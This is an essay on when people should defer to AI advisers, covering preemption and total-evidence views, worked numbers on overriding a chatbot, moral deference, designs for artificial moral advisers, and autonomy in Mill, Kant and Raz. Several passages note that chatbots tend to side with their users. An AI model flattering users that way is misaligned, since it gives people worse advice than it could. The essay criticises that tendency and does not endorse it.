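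Jäger has another objection, which the exception doesn't answer. Good teachers want their pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong and what was right in it, and seldom want them to swap their own reasons for the teacher's conclusion. Joan might accept the chatbot's answer about her pension and still want to know why March matters, so that she could recognise the same problem in her next job. This is a reason to ask for an explanation as well as a verdict, but it doesn't show that her own answer should count against the verdict in the meantime.

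### Absurd verdicts and bad authorities

Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption more completely than Jäger does, and her objections concern authorities who are badly wrong. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you should obviously refuse, but on the preemption view you seem to have given up the reasons you would need to refuse.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, replies that the layperson keeps every reason that doesn't depend on the expert's special field. Jäger's survey lists the main kinds: other authorities disagree, the expert has made a mistake in logic, or the claim has consequences that another field shows to be false. But Grundmann doesn't think that seeming absurd is in itself a reason to reject a verdict. Even an answer that anyone can prove may seem absurd. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, most people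 would expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground. The gap would in fact be about 1.9 metres all the way round, because adding to a circle's circumference adds about a sixth as much to its radius, whatever the circle's size.

Lackey also argues that preemption traps people who grew up trusting the wrong authorities. Someone raised by white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leader is more likely to be right than he is himself. Jäger replies that the leader isn't an authority, because an authority must actually be in a better position to know. That protects the theory but, as Jäger admits, doesn't help the follower, who can't tell real authorities from false ones.

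Her third kind of case is a doctor who abuses a patient while assuring her that the procedure is standard. Hexsel replies that the patient should defer only to what the doctor actually believes, which a lie doesn't reveal. He doesn't discuss chatbots, but his reply raises a problem for deferring to them. If a chatbot tends to agree with its users, its reply to Joan may not be the best estimate it could have produced, so she might be deferring because of an ability the chatbot didn't use in answering her.

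Hexsel's definition of an authority also limits where the view applies. An authority must hold a substantial number of true beliefs in its field, and he accepts that most philosophers would fail this test in philosophy. A chatbot could pass it on pension rules, but it is hard to see how one could pass it on whether people should leave their jobs, since there is no large body of established truths about that.

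### Lange's four conditions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI. He thinks that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, because they are more reliable than the people who use them. He sees why preemption might look even more attractive with AI than with human experts, since a narrow system doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. But he thinks the usual objections also become stronger. An excellent record encourages users to assume that the system has already taken into account whatever they know. The system often shows no hesitation that would warn them of a mistake. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasons in its favour has none to replace them.

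Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, which he turns into a rule. You should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has shown its reliability.
2. There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
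4. You have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise you should defer.

Joan's pension question might meet none of the four conditions for withholding. The chatbot has done well on such questions in her tests, she knows of no bias in how it reads pension rules, nobody at the pension scheme has contradicted it, and she has nothing to add. Its verdict that she should leave her job meets the first condition, because nobody has shown that chatbots are reliable about career decisions. It probably meets the second too, given what Cheng and colleagues found about chatbots taking their users' side. It also meets the fourth if she has forgotten to mention that every November she feels like resigning. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. His best candidates are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical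 trials and let doctors question odd results.

Lange's rule is closer to Constantin and Grundmann's than the names of the two views suggest. They too let you keep evidence that the authority missed, and deny that the verdict carries any special weight outside the authority's field. When none of Lange's conditions holds, his user defers, so it isn't obvious how much weighing is left for her to do. He does want her to stay alert to new evidence, which he thinks will also help experts keep their skills, and he lets her confidence depend on more than the verdict. But his total evidence view doesn't regularly let Joan count her own opinion against a better judge's.

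The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. With a little effort, almost anyone can think of something the system didn't consider, and a person who dislikes a verdict will make that effort. Lackey suggests a stricter test, under which you adopt the authority's verdict unless you are sure it is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, answers that people are often sure of false things, and that a layperson may be sure an expert is wrong precisely because she knows so little about the subject. Whether either test helps depends on how often people are right when they think they have found an exception.

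### How often to override

Suppose Joan and the chatbot face the same 1,000 decisions, and the chatbot would get 900 of them right. In 50 of them, Joan has a fact that the chatbot lacks. She gets 99 per cent of those right, while the chatbot gets only half, or 25. The chatbot therefore gets 875 of the other 950 right, or about 92 per cent.

If Joan goes by her own judgement in those 50 cases and accepts the verdict in all the others, she gets about 49.5 of the 50 right instead of 25. Her total rises from 900 to 924.5, and her accuracy from 90 to about 92.5 per cent. She now does better than the better judge, though her own judgement is much less accurate overall. According to the track-record argument, she could at best equal the better judge, but that is true only if she can't tell which cases she judges better.

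But suppose she also thinks she has special knowledge in another 150 cases, and is mistaken. In those she is right 70 per cent of the time, while the chatbot would have been right 92 per cent of the time. She loses about 33 right answers, and her accuracy falls to about 89 per cent, which is worse than if she had never overridden the chatbot. She breaks even at about 111 mistaken exceptions, or roughly two for every real one.

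The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when to override a statistical formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always goes on this day of the week, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should then reject the prediction, because the formula can't take the broken leg into account. Meehl didn't mean that people should override formulas freely, and he is better known for arguing that formulas usually predict at least as well as trained clinicians. Clinicians who make exceptions too often will lose the benefit of using a formula.

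Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment gives some idea of how well people judge when to override an AI. People rejected about 20 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. If they did the same with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject about 66 right ones and only 20 wrong ones. Even if they solved all 20 of those puzzles correctly, their accuracy would fall to about 85 per cent. At those rates, overriding helps only when the system is right less than about 73 per cent of the time.

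People would presumably reject fewer answers from a system they knew to be good. Shaw and Nave's participants also had no private information about the puzzles, whereas Joan has a great deal about her life. So the calculation is a warning about rejecting an answer because it looks wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about people who reject an answer because of a fact they can name.

Counting errors equally also makes overriding look worse than it sometimes is. Suppose that each error Joan prevents in the 50 special cases would do ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, as a lapsed insurance policy might. Preventing 24.5 of those errors then counts as much as preventing 245 ordinary ones. Using her own judgement in all 1,000 cases would add about 210 ordinary errors, so she would still do slightly better than if she never overrode the chatbot. She would do far better by overriding it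 only in the 50 special cases, but if she can't identify them and the stakes are that uneven, insisting on deciding everything herself isn't foolish.

### Clear cases

Raz's critics raised a similar problem about obeying rules. If you may break a rule whenever your reasons against it are strong enough, you have to examine those reasons every time, which the rule was supposed to spare you. Raz's main reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that we can watch for clear cases and ignore the rest. Someone who has handed a decision to a better judge doesn't have to reopen it whenever she feels uneasy, but she should if something plainly unusual turns up.

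Joan could decide in advance what counts as clear. A reasonable standard is that she can state the fact in a sentence and has some way to check it, and that the chatbot didn't have that information. "My manager told me yesterday that he is leaving in March" meets this standard. "I just don't think it understands what the place is like" doesn't, though it may be true and might be a reason to describe the place to the chatbot more fully.

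She also has an option that Meehl's clinicians lacked. A formula with no entry for broken legs can't take one into account, but Joan can tell the chatbot about her manager's departure and ask again. Lange suggests this as one way for people to bring in reasons that an AI system hasn't considered. Asking again is often better than overriding the chatbot's advice, because the new fact may matter less than she thinks. The chatbot may have recommended leaving mainly because the firm's sales were falling, in which case her manager's departure barely affects the recommendation.

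One difficulty is that Joan can't report a fact whose importance she hasn't noticed. People in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment often left out symptoms that would have changed the answer. Another is that a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may change its verdict because her message suggests she wants a different one. She can reduce this second problem by starting a new conversation and including the manager's departure among the other facts, without mentioning the earlier advice or her opinion of it. If the verdict is now "stay", she has found her broken leg and didn't need to override the chatbot. If it is still "leave" and she still disagrees, she should be less sure that this is one of her 50 cases.

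## Whether moral questions can be left to someone else's judgement

Joan believes that matter consists of atoms because physicists say so, and nobody thinks she should have done the experiments herself. Suppose she also comes to believe that eating meat is wrong, and her only reason is that a thoughtful friend, who is usually right about such things, told her so. Many people still find it odd to believe this on a friend's word, even if they agree that eating meat is wrong.

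Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. Such deference seems odd, and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains why that is puzzling. If there are moral truths and people can learn them from one another, then someone who defers to a friend has gained some knowledge, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with that.

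In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) separates three kinds of apparent moral deference. A person might rely on a friend only for a fact, such as how much pigs can suffer, which Howell finds unproblematic. She might rely on the friend to work out what her own values imply, as a believer might ask a priest whether honouring her parents permits a kind lie. Or she might adopt a value from the friend that she didn't have before, which Howell finds the most troubling.

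The dispute is easier to judge in a case where somebody has to act. Dr Mehta is on night duty when a man with a blood infection refuses antibiotics. He is feverish and frightened. He can repeat what she has told him about the risks, but he keeps coming back to his brother, who died in a hospital. Without treatment he will probably die. She leans towards treating him against his will. Dr Lowe, a colleague who has dealt with many such refusals and judges them better than she does, thinks she should respect the patient's refusal. Suppose the law would permit either choice.

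How likely the man is to die is a medical question, and how much he understands is largely one too. No one would object if Dr Mehta deferred to someone else on both. But she also has to decide the moral question of how much he must understand for his refusal to be binding when his life is at stake.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

Hills's main objection is that deference doesn't give you moral understanding. On her account, understanding why an act is wrong requires being able to follow someone's explanation of why it is wrong and give one in your own words. You also need to be able to draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases.

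Suppose Dr Lowe says only "respect his refusal", and Dr Mehta does. A week later a woman refuses the same drug because she believes the nurses are poisoning her. If Dr Mehta had understood the reason for Dr Lowe's advice, she might see that the man's fear came from something that happened to his family, while the woman's comes from a delusion. Since she knows only the advice, she can't tell whether it applies again.

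Hills also thinks that understanding affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right, so it lacks moral worth. Howell disagrees, arguing that a girl who learns from her priest that lying is wrong can later tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so.

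Howell seems right about the girl, though Hills could answer that "lying is wrong" is still not the reason why lying is wrong. For Dr Mehta, it hardly matters which of them is right. If she leaves the man alone on Dr Lowe's word and this is the right thing to do, the lower moral worth of her action doesn't make him worse off.

Hills accepts that her argument describes an ideal that not everyone should try to live up to. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one had better not start. Likewise, people whose moral judgement is poor may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), argues against her earlier work that even if relying on moral testimony is less than ideal, we would not necessarily do better to disregard it.

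Dr Mehta can also ask Dr Lowe for his reasons, so she doesn't have to choose between his verdict and understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them when the exchange is cooperative rather than deferential. Hills objects to accepting verdicts without reasons, but not to advice that people assess for themselves. In practice, her objection means that Dr Mehta should get the reasons too if there is time.

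### A reliable app and a poor character

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with leaving moral questions to someone else. He describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it, but can't explain herself and struggles to follow anyone else's theory. She lacks understanding as Hills defines it, but she has an admirable quality that people who simply look up the answers lack.

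Howell imagines Google Morals, an app that reliably answers moral questions. Gary wants to do right but distrusts his own judgement, so he consults the app about everything. Howell thinks the problem lies in Gary's character rather than his actions. A generous person gives, is glad to give, and sees when giving is called for, and these dispositions support one another. Gary can learn from the app that he ought to give, yet still resent doing so. Howell compares him with someone who accepts on good authority that *Aida* is a great opera but feels nothing when he hears it.

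This could affect the man's care. If Dr Mehta respects his refusal only because Dr Lowe told her to, she may write it in the notes and move on to the next patient. A doctor who felt for herself why his refusal mattered would be more likely to sit down with him, ask about his brother, and find out whether he would accept tablets at home. The verdict "respect his refusal" leaves many such choices open, and much of what she does will depend on her character.

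But deferring need not make her character worse. Hills replies to Howell that a belief taken on trust may fit well with everything else a person believes, and can be a first step towards feeling as she should. People can also work out for themselves that they ought to help the needy, yet still not care much. Howell's argument gives more reason to worry about someone like Gary, who defers habitually, than about a doctor who defers once on a hard case.

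In another of his examples, you lose your memory and discover that you used to believe your wife's name was Lanie. You should probably believe it again. But if you discover that you used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems much stranger to adopt that belief again just because you once held it. You have no special reason to think that your old self was dishonest or incompetent, so doubts about whether the adviser is reliable can't fully explain why moral deference seems odd.

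### Checking a moral adviser

Those doubts may still be a good reason not to defer. In the case of Dr Mehta, we assumed that Dr Lowe is the better judge, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath asks how anyone could know that. We can check a weather forecaster by waiting for the weather, but McGrath argues that we have to use our own moral reasoning to check someone's moral judgement, since we have no independent access to the moral facts. Whether the man lives or dies wouldn't show whether Dr Lowe was right to respect his refusal or Dr Mehta was right to treat him.

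Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) replies that we can't independently check our own moral judgement either. We also can't test other people's eyesight without using our senses, yet we believe what they say they saw. Howell adds that we can test an adviser on questions we judge well ourselves and then rely on him on other questions, or hear about his reliability from people we already trust.

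Sliwa's first reply shows only that Dr Lowe and Dr Mehta are equally well placed, which isn't enough to justify deferring. If she can check neither his judgement nor her own, she has no more reason to follow his than hers. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains all of the oddness of moral deference in roughly this way. On this view, moral deference seems suspicious for the same reason as deference to a peer, someone in no better position to know than you are. If so, the oddness should fade when you have a definite reason to think the other person is better placed.

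Sliwa describes two reasons why someone else may be better placed to judge a moral question. The first is that they may be less biased. A couple wondering whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding have an interest in thinking that it is, so they do well to ask a friend who has no such interest. The second is that they may have more practice. Applying a moral idea to a particular case may be like reading an X-ray, in that people get better at spotting what matters after seeing many examples. Somebody from a large family may notice unfairness that an only child misses.

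Dr Mehta has reason to doubt her own judgement on this question and to trust Dr Lowe's, though she can't prove that he is right 90 per cent of the time, or any other percentage. Last month she let a patient refuse treatment and he died, and she has been inclined to treat everyone since. Dr Lowe has seen dozens of refusals and has talked to many of those patients, or their families, afterwards.

### When deferring might be a duty

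Even if everyone relies on moral advice, the philosophers' examples of it look bad. Sliwa thinks that something other than relying on advice is wrong in each one. A man who phones a friend to ask whether a drowning child matters more than his new suit is disturbing because he needs to ask, but given that he doesn't know, phoning is the best thing he can do. A woman who always consults her mother so that she can blame her later isn't trying to find out what is right.

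According to Sliwa, Joan's belief about meat is faulty for a different reason, which is that the question is controversial. Joan's friend thinks eating meat is wrong, but equally sensible people disagree, and if Joan had asked one of them she would now believe the opposite. Similarly, if she owned a painting that half the experts attributed to Monet and the other half thought a fake, she couldn't settle the matter by believing whichever expert she happened to meet.

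This explanation is persuasive, but it limits Sliwa's defence considerably, because the moral questions people most want an authoritative answer to tend to be controversial. Even in the hospital, if experienced doctors would divide evenly over this patient, Dr Lowe's verdict partly reflects who was on duty that night, and Dr Mehta shouldn't treat it as settling anything. But if nearly all of them would agree with him, she should give it a lot of weight. Hills accepts that Sliwa's three faults explain some of the oddness but thinks it is unsettled whether they explain all of it. Lewis (2020) is also optimistic about the case against moral deference.

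David Enoch goes further than Sliwa. In *A defense of moral deference* (2014), he argues that we sometimes have a duty to defer to a moral expert. He reasons that when we are uncertain, we ought, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If someone else is more likely to be right, we reduce that risk by doing as they say.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose Dr Mehta would decide 70 of 100 such cases rightly and Dr Lowe would decide 90. If Dr Mehta follows her own judgement instead of Dr Lowe's, she will wrong 30 patients rather than 10. Twenty more people will have had treatment forced on them, or died after a refusal that nobody should have accepted, so that she could make up her own mind. It would be hard to justify her moral independence to any of them. People may accept a higher risk of error in order to decide for themselves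 when they would bear most of the consequences, as Joan would with her job, but Dr Mehta isn't entitled to accept that risk on her patients' behalf.

Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about moral deference, and he traces it to the emotions that go with moral judgements. We want people to care about the particular things that make an act right or wrong. A good doctor cares about this man's terror of hospitals. Someone who defers may care only about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. That is a shortcoming, but a doctor who has it can still be right to defer.

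Enoch's argument is about the risk of acting wrongly, so it supports acting on a better judge's verdict more directly than it supports believing it. Howell illustrates the difference with a man who wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion on how it looks. Dr Mehta could respect the refusal because Dr Lowe is more likely to be right, and still wonder whether he is. Joan could likewise stop eating meat while she thinks about it. Acting on a verdict without adopting it gives most of the protection against acting wrongly that Enoch wants, and avoids some of the strangeness of announcing a moral conviction one can't explain.

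On balance, Dr Mehta should follow Dr Lowe's verdict if she has good reason to think he is the better judge of such refusals, and if other experienced doctors wouldn't be evenly split. If she has ten minutes, she should ask him for his reasons, partly because he may not have heard about the brother. She will also have to face the patient's family, who can fairly expect her to give them more of a reason than her colleague's opinion.

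### Four designs for an artificial adviser

Now suppose Dr Lowe is at home asleep and the hospital has an AI system for such questions. Philosophers proposed artificial moral advisers well before chatbots could fill that role, and the proposals differ greatly in what users would have to do. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) reviews the main ones.

The most ambitious design would have machines do all the moral reasoning, so Dr Mehta would only have to obey. James Gips suggested in 1995 that people might take guidance from machines because machines are tireless, impartial and consistent. Eric Dietrich even argued that such machines should eventually replace us.

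Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a more modest adviser in 2018. The user chooses a framework of values, within limits that moral experts have set in advance to exclude the worst frameworks. The system gathers the relevant facts, recommends what fits those values, and warns the user of biases or anything else that might be impairing her judgement. An earlier version, by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, had users rank their values themselves. Dr Mehta would have to know what she values, say so honestly, and trust the system to work out what follows.

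But she is unsure about her values. She cares about both the man's freedom and his life, and she doesn't know which should prevail when he is half delirious. If the system asks her to rank them, she has to settle the very question she wanted help with. The warnings look more useful. A system that told her she had been awake for nineteen hours, and had overridden the last three refusals by patients over seventy but none by younger ones, would help her a good deal without having to be right about morality.

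Landes and colleagues object that this kind of adviser never pushes users to question their initial values, and that users may feel their moral work is done once they have set it up. The objection seems fair, though it applies equally to a person who consults only her own conscience.

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant designed to avoid this problem. It has no preset values and doesn't tell users what to do. It supplies facts, asks users what they mean by their terms, points out contradictions and possible biases, and helps them carry out what they decide. It might ask Dr Mehta whether she would have doubted the man's understanding if he had said "yes" to the antibiotics. If not, she has overlooked that she needs a reason to demand more of him when he says "no". There may be one, since more is at stake if he refuses.

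This design requires time, effort and a willingness to be told that one is being inconsistent, all of which are scarce at four in the morning. It also does not stop a user from reasoning carefully to the wrong answer. If the questions raised Dr Mehta's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, while a verdict from an equally good system would have raised it to 90, then ten more patients in every hundred would be subject to a wrong decision for the sake of her moral education.

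A fourth design, iSAGE, comes from Giubilini, Voinea and their co-authors. They call it a digital ethical twin: a language model trained on the user's own ethical views and past decisions. They intend it to prompt reflection by showing people what they value and how that has changed. It could be illuminating when used that way, but people might simply do what their twin recommends and feel that they had decided for themselves. Howell's example of the man with amnesia suggests that deferring to your own earlier opinions is no less odd than deferring to somebody else's.

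### Inspiring people or instructing them

Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic assistant and iSAGE because they think artificial advisers should inspire people instead of instructing them. What they call an "authority machine" is like a friend who tells you that it is raining, so that you depend on his word, while an "inspiration machine" is like a friend who points at the window so that you see for yourself.

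Pointing helps with McGrath's problem because you can learn from someone who has no idea what he is talking about. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has messed up her statistics. She thinks back over her draft and realises that this time she has. She didn't need to know whether he was reliable, because she could check the statistics. Similarly, a user who sees for herself why a moral consideration matters has less need to check the machine's track record on moral questions.

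However, she can be mistaken about having seen it. In the experiments Landes ran with other colleagues, moral advice from GPT-4o moved people towards either side of the same dilemmas. A machine that asked well-chosen questions could presumably do the same, and its users might be even more confident that they had reached the conclusion themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recognise that "are you sure you want the steak?" can be an instruction phrased as a question. They say the important thing is whether users treat the output as something to think about, and they concede that this would be hard to encourage in people who expect AI assistants to make life easier.

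Their argument also depends on the adviser's purpose, which they take to be moral enhancement. By this they mean improving people's motives, and they say that from this perspective consequences matter less than motivation. Inspiration suits that aim, but it is a strange aim for a hospital at night, where the patient has the most at stake. They also don't test any of the designs on users, so we don't know whether talking to a Socratic machine would make people better.

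Hospitals already reconcile the two aims when they train doctors. A trainee examines the patient and says what she would do, and a senior doctor questions her and takes over if she is about to make a serious mistake. An artificial adviser could similarly ask Dr Mehta for her view, question it for as long as the patient's condition allows, and then give its own recommendation with reasons. She would learn from most cases, and the patient wouldn't suffer for the sake of her learning. But the recommendation is only worth having if the system is a better moral judge than she is.

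### What "more reliable" would mean

That condition means different things depending on what morality is. According to moral realists, some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, so a reliable adviser is one whose verdicts usually match the moral facts. McGrath sees a puzzle for realists. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as natural as deferring to a geographer, but it doesn't. Sliwa denies that there is a puzzle, because she thinks moral deference is as respectable as other kinds.

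If moral realism is true, a machine could be a better moral judge than any human, but it would be very hard to show that it is. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so a model trained on the medical writing of 1950 would probably have advised doctors to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. That advice would have accurately reflected expert opinion, but realists who think patients were always entitled to the truth would say it was wrong. Today's models could have similar faults that we can't yet see.

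A relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to some set of standards. If the standards are a society's, the 1950 model may have given correct advice for its time. A system that accurately reports what its society accepts would also be a reliable moral adviser by definition, and we could test it with surveys. But Dr Mehta and her patient may come from communities that disagree about when a sick man's decision is final, and perfect knowledge of both sets of standards wouldn't settle which the system should apply.

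Even if moral standards are each person's own, there may be reason to trust someone else's moral judgement. Hills remarks that there seems to be none, but people often misjudge what their own standards imply, especially when they are tired or have something to gain. A system could be better than Dr Mehta at working out what she would conclude after a night's sleep and a full review of the facts. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would suit this kind of relativist very well, and it could build up a track record, because she could say the next day whether it had been right.

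Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval or the acceptance of a norm, rather than describe facts. On the simplest version, calling Dr Lowe more reliable than Dr Mehta on moral questions makes little more sense than calling him more reliable about whether olives are nice. Sliwa points out that this version has trouble explaining how people can disagree about morality at all. More sophisticated expressivists allow for moral disagreement, and some also allow for learning about morality from others. Allan Gibbard holds that, in the right conditions, I have some reason to accept a norm if someone else independently finds it credible.

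Gibbard's principle is hard to apply to chatbots because it concerns someone who finds a norm credible, and it is far from clear that a chatbot finds anything credible. If it doesn't, its advice might still be good evidence of what well-informed people would accept, but it wouldn't count as another independent judgement in favour of the norm.

Dr Mehta's hospital doesn't have to settle any of this before it buys a system. On all of these views except the crudest expressivism, an adviser is better for getting the facts right, treating similar patients alike, and not letting the doctor's fatigue affect the answer. The hospital can test for all three. The views differ on what a good result would show. If the doctors nearly always endorse the system's recommendations after a week's reflection, an individual relativist has most of the evidence she could want that the system is reliable, but a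 realist has learned only that it agrees with the doctors, who may all be wrong.

### Objections that apply only to machines

All of Howell's complaints about Gary would still apply if Gary had consulted an infallible priest instead of an imaginary app. Hills's objection also applies to any adviser who gives verdicts without reasons, and chatbots, if anything, give reasons more readily than most advisers. These arguments are grounds for caution about moral deference in general, but not for preferring Dr Lowe to an equally reliable machine.

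McGrath's problem also applies to human advisers, but it is worse with a machine. Dr Mehta has watched Dr Lowe with patients, knows who trained him, and has seen him change his mind. High ratings for a chatbot's moral advice are a poor substitute for that knowledge. But a chatbot has not recently lost a patient and has no friend on the ward, either of which could bias a doctor. Sliwa's argument from bias would therefore sometimes favour asking the chatbot, provided that it doesn't just agree with the user.

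Other objections do depend on the adviser being a machine. One is Sparrow's objection that a machine has no standing to give moral advice because it has no life to back it up. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, develops another from Aristotle. On this view, feelings such as pity, fear and shame are part of how we perceive what matters morally. We recognise another person's suffering as important partly because it can pain us. An artificial agent without such feelings would therefore lack some of what it needs to judge well.

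That may be true of how humans perceive suffering, but a system might give a patient's terror the right weight without feeling anything, just as a chatbot's advice could take the pride of Joan's father into account. The objection is still a reason for caution in unfamiliar cases, where the usual signs may be missing and a person who felt something was wrong would look again. Yang also expects people to stay involved in moral decisions because machines can't bear responsibility for them. That seems optimistic, given the experiments in which people accepted most of an AI's wrong answers to simple puzzles.

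The number of people who consult the same machine may matter more than what it feels. According to Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, Iskra Fileva argues that we each have a duty to exercise our own moral judgement, because a community finds and corrects its moral mistakes together, and those who only defer free-ride on everyone else's efforts. It matters little when one tired doctor defers to Dr Lowe, because Lowe's other colleagues will still argue with him, and if he accepts refusals too readily, the harm is confined to one hospital.

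If 500 hospitals used the same system, a similar fault would affect patients in all of them, and doctors used to accepting its recommendations would be less likely to notice. A very popular human adviser could cause the same problem, but one person couldn't advise 500 hospitals at once. Hospitals could reduce the danger by having doctors record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. In an emergency, Dr Mehta might still follow that recommendation. But if she and doctors elsewhere kept disagreeing with the system about frightened patients who had lost a relative in hospital, somebody could review those cases to see whether the doctors had noticed something the system had missed.

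## What is lost by not choosing for oneself

Suppose the system never made a mistake, so the hospitals would risk nothing by sharing it. Suppose too that relying on it left people as good at making decisions as before. Joan could then ask it whether to leave her job and be sure of getting the better answer. If she would still lose something by letting that answer decide for her, the loss must come from not having chosen for herself.

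The fourth premise of the argument for deferring is that nothing you lose by it outweighs what you gain. We can argue against this premise without mentioning errors or fading skills:

1. A good life is partly one directed by the person living it.
2. Letting a system decide removes that direction.
3. Better outcomes do not fully make up for the loss.

The word "fully" is ambiguous. It may mean only that something is left to regret, as when a woman is glad she sold her grandmother's house and still misses it. Deferring could still be worthwhile in that case. The argument refutes the fourth premise only if Joan would be worse off overall by deferring, which depends on how much the particular choice matters.

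### Mill and the plan of life

The best-known defence of the first premise is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues against simply following custom, which he treats much as Joan might treat a chatbot's verdict. He accepts that custom is evidence of what other people have learned and deserves some deference. But their experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. A custom may also be sound in general but wrong for a particular person. Even if it is sound and suits him, someone who follows it merely because it is the custom makes no choice. He therefore gets no practice in judging or in wanting what is best, and Mill thinks these powers, like muscles, improve only with use.

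A system that was always right about Joan would avoid the first two problems. The third matters much less if her powers of judgement stay strong without exercise. But Mill makes another point, which holds even on both assumptions. He grants that a man might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgement, and asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He thinks it matters what sort of people we are as well as what we do. If machines in human form could build our houses, try our court cases and even say our prayers, he thinks we would lose a lot by exchanging even the rather stunted people of his own day for them.

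This shows that we value people for more than what they get done, but not that Joan's life goes worse when she follows good advice. We may admire a man who sails himself across the Atlantic more than one who takes the ferry, without thinking the passenger has missed out.

A closer test is to imagine two women with the same jobs, homes, friends and degree of contentment. One chose her life, and the other did whatever the system told her. Most parents would probably prefer their daughter to be the first woman, which gives Mill some support. But they sacrifice nothing by preferring this, and the preference may come from a habit of distrusting advisers, though we have stipulated that there is no reason for distrust here. It would be more revealing to ask how much contentment they would have her give up to be the first woman. I doubt that many would give the same answer for every kind of choice.

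Most choices express nothing about the person who makes them. If a system picks Joan's toothpaste or her car insurance, her life doesn't seem any less her own. This is consistent with Mill's claim, since a person can largely direct her own life without ever thinking about toothpaste. But small choices can add up. Joan loses nothing if a system once tells her what to cook on Sunday or whom to ring, but if it tells her whom to ring every week for ten years, it will have decided a good deal about which friends she kept.

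### Kant's doctor and Raz's condition

Immanuel Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) calls people immature when they cannot use their own understanding without someone else's guidance, and holds them responsible for this if they lack courage rather than intelligence. Kant's example is a man who needn't think as long as he can pay for a book to understand things for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a doctor to judge his diet, all roles that a paid chatbot could now fill.

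Kant blames laziness and cowardice when people let a doctor choose their diet. He doesn't complain that the diet is bad, so his objection might seem to apply to a perfect adviser too. But Joan could have better reasons for deferring, such as having forty decisions to make this month and wanting to keep her attention for the six she cares about. Kant also accepts that an officer on duty must carry out his orders and a citizen must pay his taxes, as long as both are free to criticise the rules in public. He seems to object more to giving up the right to question another person's decision than to acting on it.

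Neither Mill nor Kant gives a rule for telling which choices a person should keep, but Joseph Raz comes closer. His normal justification thesis would give authority to whoever helps us act on our reasons better than we could alone. But he adds an independence condition, which he revisits in *The Problem of Authority*. It requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons be better than deciding for ourselves without the authority's help. Where deciding for ourselves matters more, the authority has no claim on us, however good its judgement is. So even Raz, whose theory supplied the main argument for letting a better judge's verdict replace our own reasons, thinks some matters are exempt.

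The condition doesn't specify which matters these are, but it exposes a problem with assuming that the system is always right. Suppose it is more important for Joan's cousin Clara to choose her own husband than to choose the best one. A system that took everything into account would then leave the choice to her. She could still lose something by relying on a system that is always right about how things will turn out but leaves out the value of having chosen for herself.

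### Choosing who decides

Defenders of deference can dispute the second premise by pointing out that delegating is itself a choice. Someone who hires an architect has directed the building of her house, though she didn't decide where the pipes go. Joan can also withdraw her trust in the system whenever she likes.

This reply works well when she has set the aim and the task is limited, but less well as she delegates more. If a man decides at twenty to do whatever his guru says, and does so until he dies at eighty, he has directed his life in the sense that he made one decision about it. It matters somewhat that he was always free to leave. But if the guru never makes a mistake, the man never has the usual reason to reconsider, and he might go decades without asking whether he still wants what he wanted at twenty.

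Kant thinks a person may postpone his own enlightenment for a short while, but may not renounce it. He also says that a people could accept a fixed religious order for a brief, specified period while it waited for something better, but could never bind itself or its descendants permanently. By this standard, Joan could reasonably let a system run her finances in the year after a bereavement. She should be more careful about an arrangement with no end date, even if she is free to cancel it, because she may never get round to considering whether to.

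People also limit their future choices for good reasons. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. He directed his life better by briefly giving up control. Joan does something similar if she tells a system to hold back any email she writes to her manager after ten at night.

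But Ulysses had already decided what he wanted, and his crew carried out his judgement against a temptation he had foreseen. When Joan asks whether she should leave her job, she has no earlier judgement for the system to carry out. The ropes also helped Ulysses only because he couldn't undo them, so a defender of delegation can't use his example to justify an arrangement and also argue that the same arrangement is harmless because we can revoke it.

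### The Claude Boys

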